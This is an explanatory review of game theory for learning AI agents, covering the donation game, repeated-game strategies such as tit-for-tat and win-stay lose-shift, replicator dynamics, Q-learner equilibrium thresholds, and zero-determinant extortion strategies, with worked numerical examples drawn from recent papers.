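# Game theory for AI agents that learn: one-shot, repeated and evolutionary games at computational speed

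## The games, the learners and the ways to count time

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern launched the field in the 1940s, and John Nash added its central concept, equilibrium, a few years later. Biologists took up the theory in the 1960s and 1970s, partly to explain why animals of the same species often settle conflicts by posturing instead of killing each other. They replaced the reasoning player with a population in which more successful behaviour spreads.

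An AI agent, meaning a program that picks its own actions from what it observes, fits neither picture well. It need not work out an equilibrium before it moves, and it does not keep an inherited behaviour for life. Training changes it, a long exchange can change how it plays, and its owner can delete it and run more copies of a rival. It is therefore an open question how far the older results on cooperation apply to such agents. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers worked out most known routes to cooperation for behaviour that spreads by natural selection or imitation. Those results do not establish that an individual can learn to cooperate from its own experience.

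### One round

Much of the theory rests on a small game called the donation game. Two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b, where b is greater than c. A player who defects loses nothing and gives nothing. The table below shows the payoffs when b = 3 and c = 1. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

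| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3. If the other player defects, cooperating earns −1 and defecting earns 0. Defecting earns 1 more in both cases because it saves the cost c and doesn't affect what the other player gives.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could defect and get 3 instead of 2. The outcomes where only one player cooperates are not equilibria either, because the cooperator could defect and get 0 instead of −1. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it gives each player 0, although both would get 2 if they cooperated. The donation game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma.

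In *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, Sigmund (2011) notes that defection is also the best reply to every mixture of moves, so randomising does not help. In his version of the game, a gift of 15 dollars costs the giver 5, the same ratio of three to one. He answers the objection that decent people care about each other by pointing out that the payoffs are supposed to include such concerns already. Someone who values the other player's 3 dollars enough to give up 1 has different payoffs, and so is playing a different game.

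### Many rounds with the same partner

In a repeated game, a player can respond to what the other did earlier. But if both players know which round is the last, that round is a one-shot game and defection is the best move in it. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the start. Theorists usually avoid this by leaving the end uncertain. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, assume a constant probability that another round follows each round. They write this probability as δ, but here it is γ, the discount factor. At γ = 0 the game is one-shot and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. At γ = 0.9 the players meet for 10 rounds on average, and at γ = 0.999, the value in the paper's simulations, they meet for 1,000.

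The discount factor γ can also be read as the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this one's. The arithmetic is the same. A player who gets 2 every round from mutual cooperation has a total of 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + …, which equals 2/(1 − γ), or 20 when γ = 0.9. A player who defects at once against a partner who responds by defecting forever gets 3 and then nothing. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium if γ is high enough for the game's payoffs, though mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. For AI agents, it helps to keep the two readings apart because the chance of another round depends on the situation, while a programmer chooses the weight on future reward, and the two need not match.

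A strategy in a repeated game is a rule for what to do after every possible history, so there are infinitely many strategies. Researchers often restrict themselves to memory-one strategies, which look only at the last round. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) represents each one as four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and the player's own move comes first.

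| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until a defection occurs and then defects forever. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move last round and defects otherwise. All three start by cooperating, so any two of them playing each other will cooperate in every round, and an observer could not tell them apart. Other rules cooperate with some probability between 0 and 1. They include generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection, and the extortion strategies, which hold one player's gain at a fixed multiple of the other's.

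The differences appear after a mistake. Suppose two players use the same rule and player A accidentally defects in round 2. Each cell below gives A's move and then B's, and the last column gives the total payoffs over the five rounds. Without the mistake, each player would have earned 10.

| Both use | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total for A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
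| Tit-for-tat | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD | 6, 6 |
| Grim trigger | CC | DC | DD | DD | DD | 5, 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC | 9, 5 |

Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting after the mistake until another mistake interrupts them. Two grim trigger players never return to cooperation. In its four-number form, grim trigger also reacts to a player's own defection; if it reacted only to the other player's, the collapse would come one round later. Two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect for one round and return to full cooperation in round 4. But win-stay, lose-shift does worse than the other two rules against an opponent that always defects. It cooperates every second round and loses 1 each time, whereas tit-for-tat and grim trigger lose 1 only in the first round.

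Experimenters sometimes add such accidents on purpose. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) pits strategies written by language models against each other, and in some matches each move has a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

### Strategies in a population

In evolutionary game theory, players don't have to choose their strategies. Each member of a large population carries a strategy and plays against others it meets at random. The payoff is average reproductive success, which Sigmund describes as what counts in Darwinian evolution. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) allows strategies to spread through inheritance, learning, copying or even infection. Glynatsi and colleagues stress that these routes are not interchangeable. Imitators need to know what others are doing and which of them is doing well, whereas inheritance requires no thought.

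John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the matching idea of stability, the evolutionarily stable strategy, in 1973. Once nearly everyone uses such a strategy, a rare alternative cannot displace it. The common strategy is called the resident and the rare one the mutant. The resident is stable if it earns more against itself than the mutant earns against the resident. If those two payoffs are equal, the resident must earn more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself.

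In the one-shot donation game, always defecting is evolutionarily stable, because a defector gets 0 against defectors and a lone cooperator gets −1. In the repeated game, tit-for-tat is not evolutionarily stable by the strict definition, although it can keep out a few defectors when the game is long enough. If players never make mistakes, a mutant that always cooperates gets exactly what the residents get in every pairing, so its share can drift upwards. Defectors that arrive later can then exploit these cooperators.

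The replicator equation turns this into a process in time. In the form that Hofbauer and Sigmund give, a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff:

dx/dt = x (f − f̄)

A strategy's share of the population changes at the rate x(f − f̄), where x is the share, f is the strategy's payoff and f̄ is the average payoff. In this example, half of a population playing the one-shot donation game cooperates and half defects. *An optimal strategy to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates each type's payoff by weighting the entries of the payoff table by the chance of meeting each kind of opponent. Cooperators earn 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, and defectors earn 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, so the average is 1. The cooperators' share changes at the rate 0.5 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.25, and after a time step of 0.1 it has fallen from 50% to 47.5%.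 Repeating the calculation in ever smaller steps takes the share below 1% at about time 4.6. The average payoff falls towards zero as cooperators decline, even though the type that gains share is always the better-paid one.

The equation assumes a very large population that mixes at random, and it does not allow for new strategies. It does not always lead to a Nash equilibrium. In some versions of rock-scissors-paper, the shares cycle forever in widening loops, and Hofbauer and Sigmund report that every reasonable adjustment process fails to reach equilibrium in some game. This problem does not arise in the one-shot donation game. The equation also does not specify how long a unit of time is, so the 4.6 units could be days or centuries, depending on how quickly a payoff turns into more copies.

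### AI players and how their strategies change

The simplest AI player in this field is a reinforcement learner, a program that tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought higher rewards. One common kind, the Q-learner, keeps a table that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. Geng and colleagues' Q-learners observe the last round's moves, take the action with the highest estimate most of the time, and otherwise choose at random. After each move, the program shifts that action's estimate part of the way towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate for the next situation. If all estimates are zero, each shift covers a tenth of the distance, and the agent receives 3 for defecting against a cooperator, its estimate for defecting in that situation rises from 0 to 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The agent will then favour defection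 in that situation until later experience corrects it.

The other main kind of player is a language model, a neural network trained to continue text. It receives the rules and the record of play in words and writes its move. A reinforcement learner's updates are designed to raise its reward, so the payoffs in the table drive its behavior. But a language model told that mutual cooperation is worth 2 may respond to that number, to the word "cooperate", or to the many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma in its training text.

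Such players can come to play differently in three ways. The most familiar is a parameter update. Parameters are the stored numbers that determine behaviour, such as the few entries in a Q-learner's table or the billions of connection weights in a large model. Training changes them, and the change lasts until further training.

An agent that learns in context keeps its parameters fixed and changes its behaviour as the history of the current game grows. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks against opponents that followed randomly drawn memory-one rules, without telling the networks which rule they faced. The networks learned to identify the opponent from its moves and settle on a best reply within a single game. When the researchers froze one network's parameters, it still adapted within each game,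 and a second network learned to exploit the way it adapted. A frozen network is formally a fixed strategy with a long memory, but it behaves like a learner during a game, which changes its opponent's best reply.

The third way is selection among copies or versions, which doesn't require any individual to learn. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each task. The agents solved arithmetic problems for pay. When an agent went bankrupt, the model created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Agents received no feedback, had no memory and did not know the payment rule. Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in a market that fined wrong answers.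 It fell from 37% to 10% in a market that charged for every unit of text the agents produced, because shorter working led to more mistakes.

Some of the rise may come from the rewriting itself. Accuracy also rose from 38% to 67% in a control condition where agents disappeared at random, though this change was not statistically significant with ten runs. But both markets differed significantly from the control at the end, so selection contributed to the result in each. The agents never played against one another directly, so the experiment demonstrates selection but does not test cooperation.

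Other researchers calculate the effects of selection. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), the inherited traits are a user's choice of language model and the attitude the user asks it to take. Less successful users copy these traits from more successful ones. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies replicator dynamics to a population of agents built on Kimi-K2. The population starts with equal shares of three types of agent, each with a different objective.

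### Five units of time

A round is one choice by each player together with the payoffs that follow. An episode is a run of rounds that begins with an empty record. Weis and colleagues use episodes of 100 rounds, and the tournaments in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* consist of matches of 1,000 rounds. An update is one revision of an agent's parameters. The designer chooses how many rounds go into each update, and the Q-learners of Geng and colleagues collect a batch of interactions before each one. A generation is one cycle of selection and copying in a population. Wall-clock time is the time that passes on an ordinary clock.

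Older theory places play and strategy change on well-separated time scales. Glynatsi and colleagues describe a short one, on which players with fixed strategies meet, and a long one, on which strategies change. AI agents can break that separation. The networks of Weis and colleagues adapt from round to round within an episode while training alters their parameters across episodes, so the same player learns in two ways at different speeds.

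Counts in one unit of time are also hard to convert into another. The market of Pilgrim and colleagues started with 20 agents and ran for 25 rounds. Where wrong answers brought fines, an average of 0.74 agents went bankrupt per round, or about 18 replacements in a run, so the large rise in accuracy took less than one full turnover of the population. In the market that charged for text, the average was 1.99 per round, or roughly two and a half turnovers. The simulations in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, by contrast, run for 2,000 generations.

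Wall-clock time also depends on how quickly the agents compute their moves. Suppose a round takes a thousandth of a second between two Q-learners and five seconds between two language models, because each model writes out its reasoning. A match of 1,000 rounds then lasts one second for the Q-learners and about 83 minutes for the language models. Playing many matches in parallel would shorten a tournament without changing the number of rounds in it.

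## When two learners settle on cooperation: mathematical results

### What equilibrium theory leaves open

If two players know which round is their last, reasoning back from that round (backward induction) leads them to defect in every round. In a donation game of exactly 100 rounds, with b = 3 and c = 1, each player then gets 0, although mutual cooperation would have given each 200.

Backward induction requires players who can count rounds and expect each other to reason the same way. A memory-one learner observes only the last pair of moves. It can't treat round 100 differently from round 50, so backward induction doesn't predict its behaviour even when the game has a fixed end.

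The folk theorem applies when neither player knows which round is the last. In the donation game, a player can guarantee an average payoff of at least 0 by always defecting. By the theorem, almost any pair of average payoffs that are both above 0 can arise in a Nash equilibrium, provided that the game can produce those payoffs and γ is close enough to 1. For example, A and B could repeat a four-round pattern in which both cooperate for three rounds and only B cooperates in the fourth. A would average 2.25 per round and B only 1.25, but B would still do better by keeping to the pattern if any departure from it led to permanent defection.

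Equal cooperation, unequal cooperation and no cooperation are therefore all possible equilibria. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, point out that equilibrium analysis alone can't determine which of these a population will reach. Predicting this requires studying how the players learn.

Most learning algorithms were designed for a single agent in an environment with fixed rules. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) examines when a game reduces to this single-agent problem. An agent can correctly treat the other players as part of its environment if they have stopped changing. If they are still learning, the environment changes as the agent learns, and the algorithms' usual guarantees no longer apply.

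### From trial and error to the replicator equation

For one type of learner, the mathematics turns out to be familiar from evolution. An actor-critic learner keeps two sets of numbers. The critic estimates how much each action is worth, and the actor holds a score for each action, with higher scores giving higher probabilities of choosing it. After each batch of experience, the learner raises an action's score in proportion to how far that action's estimated value exceeds the average over all its actions. Geng and colleagues show that if the steps are small and the critic adjusts much faster than the actor, the probability x of choosing an action follows

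dx/dt = (α/τ) x (Q − V)

Here α is the actor's step size, τ sets how strongly the probabilities respond to the scores, Q is the action's value and V is the average value. This is the replicator equation with a constant in front. The probability that one learner uses an action replaces the share of a population that uses a strategy, and estimated value replaces payoff.

If two learners each start by cooperating with probability 0.5 in the one-shot donation game, that probability falls along the same curve as the share of cooperators in the earlier example, where half the population cooperated at the start. Future rewards don't affect this, because they are the same after either action. For a learner, a unit of time has a known length of τ/α updates. With τ = 1 and α = 0.01, the 4.6 units that cooperation took to fall below 1% are about 460 updates.

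Under the replicator equation, an action whose probability has reached zero never returns. Exploration can bring it back, much as mutation can reintroduce a lost strategy in a population. A Q-learner's exploration rate, ε, is the share of its moves it picks at random. With two actions, it takes the lower-rated one in ε/2 of the rounds and so keeps gathering evidence about both. Exploration also makes each player less predictable, which changes the best reply in some games but not in the one-shot donation game, where defecting yields a payoff c higher whatever the partner does.

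Q-learners need a separate analysis because they switch actions abruptly when one estimate overtakes another. Geng and colleagues derive a test that covers both types of learner. Given a strategy for each player, the test compares the discounted total payoff from each possible action at every observation, assuming that the player returns to its strategy afterwards. If the prescribed action is strictly best at every observation, the strategies form a stable equilibrium of the learning process, and small disturbances to the estimates die out. If another action is better at any observation, no equilibrium has those strategies as the players' top-rated choices.

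The proof avoids the problem of a changing environment by covering only the neighbourhood of an equilibrium. Close enough to the equilibrium, small changes in the estimates don't alter which action ranks first, so each player's partner keeps the same strategy and the player faces an ordinary single-agent problem. The proof doesn't show that learners starting elsewhere will ever reach that neighbourhood.

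### A false resting point in the one-shot game

In the one-shot donation game, only mutual defection passes the test, whatever the exploration rate. Yet two Q-learners can get stuck mostly cooperating.

Suppose both learners start with the same estimates, update them after every round and rarely explore. While cooperation ranks first, they cooperate in most rounds, and their estimate for cooperation soon settles near its value under mutual cooperation. They seldom try defection, but a player that does usually meets a cooperator and gets 3, so the estimate for defection slowly rises until it ranks first. Both learners then defect against each other in nearly every round, and the estimate for defection drops quickly. The estimate for cooperation barely changes because they rarely use it, so cooperation soon ranks first again.

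The two estimates end up hovering around a tie. Geng and colleagues call this a pseudo-equilibrium and show that it exists when

ε < 1 − √(c/b)

For b = 3 and c = 1, the limit on ε is about 0.42. At ε = 0.1, the formula implies that the learners rank cooperation first about 97% of the time and, once random moves are included, cooperate in about 92% of rounds. At ε = 0.4, these figures fall to about 67% and 60%. Above the limit, the learners update both estimates at such similar rates that the balance breaks down and only mutual defection remains.

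The starting estimates determine whether learners end up at the false resting point. When exploration is very rare, they do so if cooperation starts with the higher estimate, or if its estimate starts above 0, the value of mutual defection. Even a pair that starts out defecting can end up there, because the estimate for defection falls towards 0 and drops below the estimate for cooperation.

Neither player remembers the last round, so this cooperation isn't reciprocity, and either player would gain 1 per round by defecting while the other cooperated. Geng and colleagues attribute the cooperation to too little exploration and biased estimates. Their derivation also relies on identical starting estimates, which make both learners switch at the same moment, and it leaves out random variation in what the learners experience. Economists disagree about whether high prices set by pricing algorithms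 have a similar cause.

### Thresholds in the repeated game

In the repeated game, a memory-one learner can respond to what happened in the last round, and cooperation can pass the test. For two grim trigger players who have just cooperated, the choice is again between steady cooperation, worth (b − c)/(1 − γ) in total, and a single payoff of b. Cooperation is better when

(b − c)/(1 − γ) > b

which simplifies to γ > c/b, or 1/3 for b = 3 and c = 1. At γ = 0.4, for instance, continued cooperation is worth 3.33 and defection 3. After a defection, the partner will defect from then on whatever the player does, so defecting saves c, and that is what grim trigger prescribes.

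Win-stay, lose-shift punishes a defection for just one round, so a player who defects gets b, then 0, and then the rewards of mutual cooperation again. Cooperation is better when

(b − c)/(1 − γ) > b + γ²(b − c)/(1 − γ)

Moving the last term to the left gives (b − c)(1 + γ) > b, and therefore γ > c/(b − c). For b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/2. Defection is worth more than cooperation at γ = 0.4 (3.53 against 3.33), but less at γ = 0.6 (4.8 against 5). The players must be more patient to sustain cooperation with the shorter punishment. If b is no more than 2c, no γ below 1 is high enough.

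After mutual defection, the partner is about to cooperate, so the comparison is the same as after mutual cooperation. If one player cooperated and the other defected, the partner is about to defect. Cooperating would then reduce the player's payoff by c and delay the return to cooperation by a round, so defecting is better, as the rule requires.

Tit-for-tat fails the test because its user copies the opponent's current move in the next round. Cooperating now therefore lowers the opponent's payoff by c and raises it by b one round later, regardless of what happened before. The best reply is to cooperate at every observation if γ is above c/b, and to defect at every observation if γ is below c/b. Tit-for-tat prescribes cooperation at some observations and defection at others, so it isn't the best reply to itself in either case. Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes can still be in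 Nash equilibrium, because they never reach the observations where the rule prescribes the wrong move, but learners that explore do reach them.

The table shows the conditions Geng and colleagues derive for two players who use the same strategy. The last two columns apply them to b = 3 and c = 1.

| Strategy | Stable when exploration is very rare | With b = 3, c = 1 | Same game at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
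| Always defect | Always | Any γ | Any γ |
| Always cooperate | Never | Never | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | Never | Never | Never |
| Grim trigger | γ > c/b | γ > 0.33 | 0.39 < γ < 0.97 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) | γ > 0.50 | γ > 0.65 |

Exploration raises the lower limit on γ for both strategies and gives grim trigger an upper limit. Two grim trigger players who have fallen into mutual defection can get out only if both happen to cooperate in the same round. When the partner sometimes cooperates at random, a very patient player does better by cooperating during the punishment to try to restart cooperation, so grim trigger stops being an equilibrium. Win-stay, lose-shift has no upper limit, but less exploration is enough to rule it out. In this example, it is not an equilibrium for any γ below 1 once ε exceeds about 0.23.

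*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) also identifies the three equilibria listed for rare exploration, among all memory-one strategies that don't randomise: always defect, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. The list depends on how much the players remember. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) gives three examples of equilibria for players who remember two rounds.

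### Getting out of mutual defection

Always defecting is stable at every γ, so even the most patient learners may never cooperate. Two proofs address how they might move from defection to cooperation.

In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) study two players who share one table of estimates, an arrangement known as self-play. They prove that the players can move from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift if the starting estimates are optimistic enough. In the donation game, their analysis gives the same γ requirement for win-stay, lose-shift that Geng and colleagues found, c/(b − c). For b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.6, their proof requires a starting estimate between 0 and 1.875 for cooperating after mutual defection, and between 1.875 and 5 for cooperating after mutual cooperation.

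The players begin by defecting and get 0 in every round. Their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls until it is below their estimate for cooperating. They now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This pattern is worth 1.875 to a player who is about to defect. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation therefore falls towards 1.875 and, before reaching it, drops below the estimate for cooperating. From then on, the players follow win-stay, lose-shift.

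The basic proof assumes no exploration, but Bertrand and colleagues extend it to learners that explore and have a small learning rate. Optimism plays much the same role here as it does at the false resting point of the one-shot game. But in the repeated game the learners end up playing win-stay, lose-shift, and a player who abandons it loses more in the next round than it gains in the current one.

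Random variation in experience can also move learners away from defection. Geng and colleagues started their simulated Q-learners with defection ranked first at every observation, in a game with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999. Averaged over 100 runs, the learners moved from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift. They did not settle on grim trigger because γ was above that strategy's upper limit, which the formulas above put at about 0.985 for the final exploration rate of 0.01. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) also describes work in which learners sustained cooperation through win-stay, lose-shift.

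This variation depends on batch size. A learner averages over the B samples in a batch before it updates, so the random error in the update is proportional to 1/√B. Cutting the batch from 64 samples to 16 doubles the error. With a small batch, a few lucky results can raise the estimate for cooperation above the estimate for defection, and if the partner then cooperates too, the rewards keep it higher. This is less likely with a large batch, where a few lucky results have little effect on the average. Chance has a similar effect in evolution, where random fluctuations in a population of N individuals are proportional to 1/√N.

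Geng and colleagues calculate how quickly learners escape mutual defection in a one-shot game called the stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. In their example, mutual cooperation pays each player 4 and mutual defection pays each 1. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 2. A defecting learner that occasionally tries cooperation gets either 0 or 4, so its estimate of cooperation's payoff swings widely. A cooperating learner that tries defection gets either 1 or 2, so its estimate of defection's payoff varies much less. Escape from defection is therefore far more likely than a return to it. According to their formula for rare exploration and a learning rate of 0.1, escape from defection takes about 1.9 times as long with each extra sample in the batch.

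That formula applies only to the stag hunt under self-play. For the repeated donation game, the evidence that noise leads learners to stop defecting comes from simulations. Noise also can't make cooperation an equilibrium if γ is below the threshold.

### Reputation and a changing environment

Cooperation can also pass the test when partners change after every round, provided that news of past behaviour travels. In Geng and colleagues' model of reputation, each player is either good or bad in the eyes of others. Under the simplest rule, called image scoring, cooperating makes a player good and defecting makes it bad. Players see a partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assume that it is good. Consider a population that cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones. A player who defects against a good partner saves c now, but with probability q the next partner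 notices and withholds b. Cooperation is the better choice if

γq > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, γq must exceed 1/3, so if players see reputations 90% of the time (q = 0.9), γ must be above 0.37. A low chance of seeing reputations has the same effect as a low weight on the future.

In this part of the analysis, the players must defect against bad partners and learn only how to treat good ones. A known weakness of image scoring is that a player who punishes a bad partner becomes bad as well. Geng and colleagues therefore also examine the "leading eight", a set of social norms under which a good player can defect against a bad one and keep its good reputation. All eight sustain cooperation when γ > c/b and players almost always see each other's reputations.

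Players may even cooperate without any information about each other, if their behaviour affects a shared environment. Geng and colleagues give the donation game two states, a rich one in which cooperation brings the partner b_A and a poor one in which it brings only b_B. Mutual cooperation leads to the rich state in the next round, and any defection leads to the poor one. Suppose that both players cooperate in both states. A player who defects saves c now and receives b_B instead of b_A in the next round, so cooperation is better if

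γ > c/(b_A − b_B)

In their simulation, b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and c = 1, so the threshold is 1/3. A strategy that cooperates only in the rich state needs only γ > c/b_A, or 1/5, but like grim trigger it is fragile when players explore. Unconditional cooperation, which is never stable in the ordinary repeated game, can be stable here because the environment penalises a defector even if the partner keeps cooperating.

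Larger groups weaken this effect. In a version where k players pay into a common pool, contributions are multiplied by r_A in the rich state and r_B in the poor one, and each defector adds to the risk of decline. If r_A and r_B differ enough, cooperation in both states is stable when k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B). With r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, cooperation is stable in groups of up to four.

### Learners that adjust how reciprocal they are

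The strategies in these thresholds prescribe a definite move after each observation. Wolfe and Plotkin (October 2026) instead study players who adjust two probabilities: p, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. (This q is unrelated to the q for reputation.) Strategies defined by p and q in this way are called reactive. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, and generous tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q above 0. Each player repeatedly changes p and q in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest, treating everyone else's current strategy as fixed. The step size depends on the player's learning rate.

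The difference r = p − q measures how strongly a player responds to its partner. If I cooperate a little more often, my partner's rate of cooperation changes by r times as much. Each extra unit of my cooperation costs me c and brings back br, so cooperating more pays only if

r > c/b

This condition has the same right-hand side as the threshold for grim trigger, but the partner's responsiveness replaces the discount factor γ. Wolfe and Plotkin use long-run average payoffs, so their players don't discount the future.

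Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players with random starting strategies, b = 1 and c = 0.5. Everyone played everyone else, then all players updated their strategies at once. When every player had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 but still averaged 0.2, the population approached generous tit-for-tat, with players cooperating almost every time their opponent had cooperated and about half the time their opponent had defected.

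In both populations, forgiveness (q) first fell to its minimum. Most players were not reciprocal enough early on to reward cooperation, so everyone cooperated less. This initial pull toward defection lowered p as well as q. Slow learners had barely changed by the time the others were mostly defecting, and against defectors the pull acts almost entirely on q, so slow learners could lose their forgiveness while keeping a high p. These remaining reciprocators made it worthwhile for others to become reciprocal, and once enough had done so, forgiveness became worthwhile too.

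To check this explanation, Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates after forgiveness had collapsed. A population that had varied rates until then still reached generous tit-for-tat when switched to low uniform rates, and one that had uniform rates still ended in defection when switched to varied rates. The outcome depended on how many reciprocal players had survived the collapse.

The proofs cover only parts of this path. One theorem gives conditions under which a population without forgiveness is certain to end in defection, and other conditions under which it moves to tit-for-tat if forgiveness stays at its minimum. Neither simulated population met any of these conditions when its forgiveness first ran out, although the one with uniform rates later met the condition for defection. The evidence for the final approach to generous tit-for-tat therefore comes from simulation. Even after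 a population gets there, one player who strays can unsettle it. In 500 simulated disturbances for each type of population, those with varied rates always recovered high reciprocity, and those with uniform rates never did.

This route to cooperation needs a population. Small random errors in the updates also led a large population with uniform learning rates to something like generous tit-for-tat, but two such learners still ended in mutual defection. With only ten players and varied rates, outcomes were mixed. The learners are also restricted to reactive strategies, which depend only on the partner's last move. They therefore can't adopt win-stay, lose-shift, the rule that Geng and colleagues' Q-learners settled on, because it also depends on the player's own last move.

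### What the proofs assume

Some of these results don't depend on how a player learns. Against a partner that actually uses grim trigger, continuing to cooperate gives a higher return than defecting when γ > c/b, whether the player is a table of eight estimates or a large neural network. The claims that learners will reach such a pair of strategies, or stay there, depend on much more specific assumptions.

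Geng and colleagues' Q-learners store a separate estimate for each action at each observation. An update after mutual defection leaves the estimates for other outcomes unchanged, and the stability proof relies on this. In a neural network, the same parameters contribute to every estimate, so learning from one outcome can change behaviour after another. A strategy that is stable for learners with separate estimates could therefore be unstable for a neural network playing the same game.

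Their analysis also assumes that learning is slow compared with play. Each update must change the estimates so little that the pattern of play settles before the next one, and the samples in a batch must be independent draws from that settled pattern. A large network that learns from a limited number of games and changes its behaviour noticeably after each update violates both conditions. Wolfe and Plotkin's players also know exactly which change would raise their payoff against the whole population, whereas a network has to estimate this from a sample of games.

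Exploration must also make every observation recur many times, which is easy when there are only four. A language model that conditions on the full record of a long game will rarely see the same record twice, so it must rely on whatever it has learned from similar records.

The proof by Bertrand and colleagues requires starting estimates within certain ranges. A programmer can set these directly in a table, but a network's first estimates come from randomly set parameters. Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the network against random play, which leads it to always defect, and then reducing exploration. They report that networks also learned to cooperate in their experiments.

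Finally, the thresholds for the repeated game apply to players whose strategies are fixed between updates and depend only on the last round. The networks trained by Weis and colleagues adapted to their opponents within a single game even when their parameters were frozen. A player can influence how such a network behaves many rounds later, and a calculation based only on the last round omits that influence.

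## Evolving populations in theory, and what a difference in speed does

### Speeding up everyone equally

Software can revise its strategy far more often than a population of animals can. In the replicator equation, that alone makes no difference to whether cooperation survives. Suppose every share changes k times as fast:

dx/dt = k x (f − f̄)

Substituting s = kt turns this back into the original equation, dx/ds = x (f − f̄). The population passes through the same shares in the same order and ends in the same place. In the earlier one-shot donation game, cooperators fell below 1% after 4.6 units of time. With k = 1,000, they would do so after 0.0046 units.

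The argument also covers two populations that play against each other. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, give each population its own rate:

dx/dt = r₁ x (f₁ − f̄₁)

dy/dt = r₂ y (f₂ − f̄₂)

Here x and y are the shares of cooperators in the two populations. Doubling both rates leaves the path unchanged, because only the ratio r₂/r₁ determines how far y moves while x moves a given distance. Doubling r₂ alone changes the path but not the resting points, so the populations may end up at a different resting point.

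For AI agents, the argument holds only if everything in the process speeds up together. A faster computer that runs the same training in half the time meets this condition. Halving the number of rounds between updates does not, because each update then rests on less evidence. This adds noise, and noise of that kind helped the Q-learners of Geng and colleagues escape mutual defection. Taking larger steps also changes more than the speed, since the equation assumes very small ones. And if an agent's partner is a person, only the agent speeds up, so the partner becomes relatively slower.

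### A strategy that fixes the split

Zero-determinant strategies show most clearly why relative speed matters. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that a memory-one player can impose a linear relation on the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. They named the strategies that do this after a step in the proof where a determinant becomes zero. These strategies include extortion strategies, which fix the extorting player's gain above mutual defection at χ times the other player's.

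Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a simple version for the donation game. The extortioner never cooperates after the other player has defected (q = 0), and after the other player has cooperated it cooperates with probability

p = (b + χc)/(c + χb)

With b = 3, c = 1 and the multiple set to 3, p is 0.6. If the other player cooperates in a share y of all rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a share 0.6y. The extortioner gains 3y and loses 0.6y, which leaves 2.4y. The other player gains 1.8y and loses y, which leaves 0.8y.

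| Other player cooperates in | Extortioner's payoff per round | Other player's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| No rounds | 0 | 0 |
| Half the rounds | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Every round | 2.4 | 0.8 |

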